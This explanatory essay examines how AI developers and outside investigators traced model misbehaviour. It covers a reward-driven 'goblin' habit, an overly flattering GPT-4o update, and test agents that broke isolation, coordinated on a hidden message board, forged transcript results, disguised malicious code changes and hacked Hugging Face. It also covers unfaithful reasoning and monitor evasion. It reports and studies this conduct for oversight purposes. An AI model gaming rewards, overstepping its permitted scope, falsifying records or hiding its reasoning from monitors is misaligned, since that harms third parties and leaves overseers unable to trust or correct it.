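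Zhao and colleagues think a habit spreads when the training prompt leaves the model close to its default state. To measure closeness, they averaged the model's activations on 10,000 web texts under each prompt and compared the direction of each average with the default. Across 15 prompts and four behaviours, habits learned with prompts further from the default were more confined, with average correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other. But the strength of the relationship varied between behaviours. Cheating on programming tests, learned with the nerdy sentence, spread considerably more than goblins did.

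Their goblin experiments used supervised fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI's Nerdy reward was part of reinforcement learning. They also tested reinforcement learning, but on coding problems with a loophole that let the model supply its own test. The model never cheated before training. After training with a prompt about being an expert programmer, it cheated in 49.8% of answers with that prompt and in 53.6% with a prompt that forbade cheating. A reward given in one condition can therefore change behaviour in others, though no one outside OpenAI has tested how far goblins would spread this way.

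The researchers largely prevented the spread by penalizing changes to the answers a model gives without a system prompt. When they trained one model on goblins with the generic prompt "You are a helpful assistant", 39.4% of its answers with other prompts mentioned goblins. The penalty cut this to 4.5% without weakening the habit where they wanted it. In the coding experiment, the penalty reduced cheating to 0.2% or less with all four prompts they tested and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

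### What each correction could repair

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. If former Nerdy users then saw goblin mentions at the same rate as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about 66%. Retiring the prompt couldn't remove the tendency from the model's parameters, so it didn't reduce goblin mentions for users of the other personalities.

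The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. Removing the reward stops new training from strengthening the habit, and filtering stops a model from learning it from old examples, so a lasting repair probably needs both. Neither affects a model that has finished training. A word filter can also discard legitimate answers about pigeons and miss metaphors about animals that aren't on its list, such as badgers.

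These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction there never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. An instruction takes effect immediately, without retraining, but it works only where someone includes it, and OpenAI published a command that removes this one. The instruction didn't address the root cause, as PC Gamer suspected, but OpenAI had presented it only as a way to limit the problem in a finished model.

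Instructions also tend to suppress a trained habit only partly. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept every harmful request, then told it in the system prompt to refuse them. It still accepted 26.2% of the requests, compared with none before the fine-tuning. OpenAI doesn't report how often goblins appeared in Codex before and after its instruction.

Developers can also return to an earlier point in training. *CheatBench* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents learned to game an honesty reward with excessive disclaimers, among other things. OpenAI's cheaper choice seems reasonable because the word was mostly harmless.

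The investigation used records of traffic, reward scores and training data, and OpenAI's account mentions no probes, steering or internal features. These records were enough to find a reward to remove, but they don't establish whether the model learned to overuse a few words or developed a broader habit of comparing things to small, troublesome creatures. The raccoons and pigeons suggest the broader habit. If so, filtering a list of words might leave much of it in place, and an internal feature that responds to all such metaphors would give developers a better way to check whether the habit remained.

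### The flattering update of April 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users. The update validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April 2025 and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

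OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It didn't identify which training change was responsible or explain why its tests had missed the problem. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, called the statement "relatively thin". Willison (2025) much preferred the longer report that followed on 2 May, which he compared to a good analysis of a service outage.

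That report, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

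Adding a reward can change which answer training favours, even if the main signal stays the same. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the candid answer. If the two signals are weighted equally, the candid answer averages 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so training favours the flattering answer. This happens whenever user ratings make up more than a third of the total weight.

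OpenAI's tests were unlikely to catch this. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured flattery. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Flattery pleases people, so a trial that measures whether they are pleased has the same weakness as a reward based on their ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

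Afterwards, the company began adding tests for flattery to its release process. It committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, such as its personality or a tendency to deceive, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its automated evaluations and user trials, and let volunteers try some updates early. Employees caught the goblins in GPT-5.5 by using it, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the new process contributed.

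OpenAI could repair GPT-4o without knowing the cause of the fault, because a version without it was only days old. The goblins had built up over several models, so returning to a model without them would have meant giving up every improvement since. OpenAI had to find the cause to keep the newer models. Its evidence for that cause is also better than its evidence about the GPT-4o fault, for which it doesn't report comparing rewards on the same tasks or retraining with one change left out.

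### What outsiders could confirm

People outside OpenAI could confirm that the goblins existed. Arena, a website where people compare models, found them in its own traffic, where no instruction against creatures applied. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from just before OpenAI published its explanation, cites that finding but also describes an hour of direct tests that turned up few goblins. In one test, GPT-5.5 was asked ten times what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, and it never mentioned a goblin. The post treats the tests as evidence that reward training was not the cause, but OpenAI then reported that it was. Ten answers reveal little about a rare habit, because if one answer in a thousand has a goblin, ten answers will contain none 99% of the time.

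Nobody outside OpenAI has checked the cause, which would require access to the rewards and the training data. OpenAI chose which figures to publish, and they are mostly percentages without the underlying counts. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting both the share of answers that contain a pattern and the share in which a reader judges it unwarranted. Suppose 20 of 10,000 answers mention goblins, and 15 of those mentions are warranted because the question was about games. If the 5 unwarranted mentions grow to 50 and the others stay the same, total mentions rise by 225% while unwarranted ones rise by 900%. OpenAI's 175% figure could also understate the change that users noticed. Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for models released up to 1 October 2026, so there is little public evidence of whether the corrections lasted.

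The overuse of "goblin" is also unusually easy to trace. A computer can count the word in millions of answers, sort training examples by whether they contain it, and compare rewards with and without it. Flattery is harder to trace because a phrase like "great idea" may be deserved praise. Somebody has to judge whether it was, and errors in those judgements affect every later step of the investigation.

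In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for publishing reports of misbehaviour sooner, even before it has explained or corrected the problem. *Be Transparent Only If Asked* (Pearl, 2026) describes the first six cases, including one in which a model made up a citation and another in which a model tried to use an exposed access key. Earlier publication gives outsiders more incidents to examine, but OpenAI still writes the reports.

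## The Hugging Face break-in: reconstructing agents' decisions from records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Counting a word in ChatGPT's traffic had helped OpenAI explain the goblins, but here investigators had to work out why hundreds of agents had spent days on something nobody had asked them to do, and they relied mainly on records of operation. OpenAI published its findings in August as the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It also let outsiders read many of the records for the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems.

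The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. To pass, an agent had to retrieve a secret string, called the flag, using only the weakness named in its task. Beginning on 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but some found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, got into Hugging Face's systems. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

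Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, after a separate alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Many of these are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This is good evidence that impossible tasks drove agents to the board, and it doesn't depend on interpreting the agents' reasoning.

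### Finding and reading the records

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another independent organization, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied roughly $400,000 of free model use for the analysis. The investigators had 1.2 million entries from the main message board, which amounted to more than 70,000 messages and files. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording a single agent's actions and written reasoning, the text a model produces while working towards its next step.

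At first, OpenAI provided only about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew random messages from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Of 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only 3 to an agent in the set, and OpenAI later traced 6. A larger check by OpenAI suggested the set covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

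OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators drew 100 new messages and found the exact action behind 93, a likely author for six more, and no likely author for the last. METR concludes that its transcripts include the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample supports this, because if the true figure were exactly 95%, a sample of 100 would have at most one missing author only about 4% of the time. Other investigators could use the same check to test a company's selection of records against a second source.

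The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. They looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, then evenly spaced the actions between those moments. If action 100 took place at 10:00 and action 120 at 10:10, they would put action 110 at 10:05. When they hid about 139,000 known times and estimated them this way, the median error was 12 seconds. But known times tend to cluster, and where they are sparse, an estimate can be hours off.

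Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour and rate the passages it found from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the top-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked what they could. They caught one analysis agent overlooking a large amount of data and another inventing differences between two datasets. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents under investigation. One summary did not say plainly that an agent had been deceptive when it wrote a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

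GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the break-in, and METR says it can't rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading. METR is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can examine by hand.

### How many agents, and why

METR estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. The first number is probably more reliable, because a text search can find agents that used the board. The second depends on a model's judgement of what counts as taking part, including preparations such as searching for credentials. Definitions can change such results a great deal. For example, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but looser criteria gave about 50%.

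OpenAI and METR disagree about the agents' motive, meaning the purpose that best explains what the agents wrote and did. OpenAI's report says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks, the same explanation Fortune (2026) had given in July. METR concludes that the agents' main purpose was to learn how the scoring program worked.

According to METR, within hours of setting up the board the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, and their reasoning shows that they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore looked for a way to fool the grader. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never included this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

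To measure motives, the investigators had a model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. The model could give an agent several labels.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, its code or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
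| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two reasons are too close to settle the disagreement. When the model had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%, but the investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. The agents' earlier actions are better evidence. The agents could already calculate the flags, and many had concluded that their tasks were impossible, so a stolen solution would have been of little use. METR's account therefore seems better for the agents that organized the work.

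The reasoning also shows that agents often recognized they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none tried to.

### Gaps in the evidence

Some activity is missing from the records because the agents' computing environments crashed and restarted from an earlier state. METR estimates that this removed 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Other transcripts end too early, and agents exchanged some messages elsewhere. The investigators never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board on 6 July while repairing the service that hosted it.

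Agents had also falsified some of the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain a false result for a command. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the transcripts show the agents preparing them. But the search missed at least one case the investigators already knew about, and a more successful forgery might leave no sign. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate these records, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two reports refer to different logs or different runs.

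The investigators couldn't run the research model either, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. Otherwise they could, for example, have replayed a transcript with a solvable task in place of the impossible one to see whether the agent still joined the attack. The driver of the self-driving car could have a traffic cone removed and watch what happened, but METR had only the record of what had already happened. OpenAI kept the model in restricted storage, so someone could still run such a test.

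OpenAI also limited the period the outside investigators were to examine, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July. How the behaviour arose in training was out of scope. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, which could take weeks or months.

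OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning. METR says the report mentions every important redaction. It also admits that while drafting, it kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected to these terms and called for a neutral investigator with editorial independence, required by law if necessary.

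### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI looked for a cause in training by searching the written reasoning from past training runs. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the hidden original and copied it, and training rewarded the result. Over part of a run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. Unauthorized messages between agents stayed about as frequent but became more serious.

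This resembles the goblin case, in which a reward also strengthened behaviour that nobody wanted. The explanation is incomplete in the same way, because OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the faulty rewards. It did test models with the system prompt and surrounding software of its coding product, and their tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. The evaluation's sparse instructions therefore probably made the incident more likely.

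OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, shut down the research model and strengthened the isolation of its test environments. In training, it is extending rewards that discourage unsafe behaviour and setting thresholds for when staff must intervene. It has expanded automated monitoring of written reasoning and actions to cover training and evaluation of its most capable models. The monitor is supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

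But people had received earlier warnings and hadn't stopped the tests. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI made repairs, and testing resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. The new rule about pausing may therefore matter more than the additional monitoring.

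There is some evidence of improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test, based on the incident, that checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show which correction helped. A test based on one incident may also miss behaviour that takes a different form.

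### Why written reasoning is incomplete

METR's findings depended on the agents' written reasoning. Their actions alone would have shown an attack on Hugging Face, but not that many agents were preparing for a check that didn't exist. The reasoning can also affect what a model does, because the model reads its earlier text as it works and can use it to carry out a long plan. OpenAI tries to avoid training directly on this reasoning, since penalizing suspicious reasoning could teach a model to stop writing it down while still misbehaving.

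A model can omit an influence without any such training. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a particular answer. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's stated opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged using the hint. After a correction for switches that would have happened by chance, Claude acknowledged it 25% of the time and R1 39%.

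They also trained a model in settings that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to use the hints on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This result is more worrying for investigators because the ExploitGym agents were also cheating to earn a reward.

If the agents mentioned only a quarter of the motives that influenced them, the 21 that wrote about helping others could mean that 84 were trying to help. The agents may well have mentioned their motives much more often than that, since a model can pick a hinted answer without writing about the hint but can hardly coordinate an attack over several days without writing about it. Investigators can also compare what an agent wrote with what it did next. A motive that never appears in the text is harder to rule out, so METR's finding that agents rarely reasoned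 about evading people is weaker evidence than its findings about the scoring program.

Written reasoning may also become less informative in newer models. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its documentation reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra is hard to monitor* defines monitorability as how much incriminating information a model's reasoning contains about its misbehaviour. OpenAI measured it in ordinary conditions and when it gave the model an incentive to evade monitoring.

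OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It bases this largely on tests that instructed the model to evade them, and it reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions overall. Even so, OpenAI's claim that its monitor would have given a day's warning is about the July agents. If a model writes less about what it is doing, the warning might come later or not at all, and investigators would have less to read afterwards.

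### Legal duties to keep records and explain decisions

METR could reconstruct the incident only because OpenAI had stored the transcripts before anyone knew they would matter. Developers therefore have to decide what to record before anything goes wrong.

The EU AI Act settles part of that decision for developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. The data must also reflect the setting where people will use the system, and developers must check it for gaps and harmful biases.

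This standard rules out some narrow datasets but doesn't guarantee that a model will learn general features. The Act allows datasets to meet it in combination. Combined data can represent every source well and still let a model use the source as a clue to the answer, as with the X-rays from two scanners.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Other articles require the companies that supply and use a system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But Article 12 doesn't require a record of the model's internal features or written reasoning, so a log may show that a loan application got a low score without showing why.

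Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from an organization that bases a decision about them on certain high-risk systems, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The duties for high-risk systems were mostly due to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same classification of listed uses, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. None of these duties would have covered the ExploitGym runs,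 because the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market.

One objection to Article 86 is that the organization that must explain a decision may not hold the evidence. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system must explain a refusal, but the supplier has the model, the training data, and perhaps the most detailed logs. The supplier must provide instructions that help the bank interpret the system's output, but general instructions don't explain one applicant's score. Hugging Face was in a similar position in July. It could examine what the intruders had done on its own servers, but OpenAI held the reasoning behind their actions.

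The bank could still learn something by resubmitting the application with a different income and seeing whether the score changes. That works only if the supplier still runs the version of the model that made the decision. The bank would therefore need a contract requiring the supplier to keep old versions and their logs, and to allow such tests for as long as a customer might ask for an explanation.
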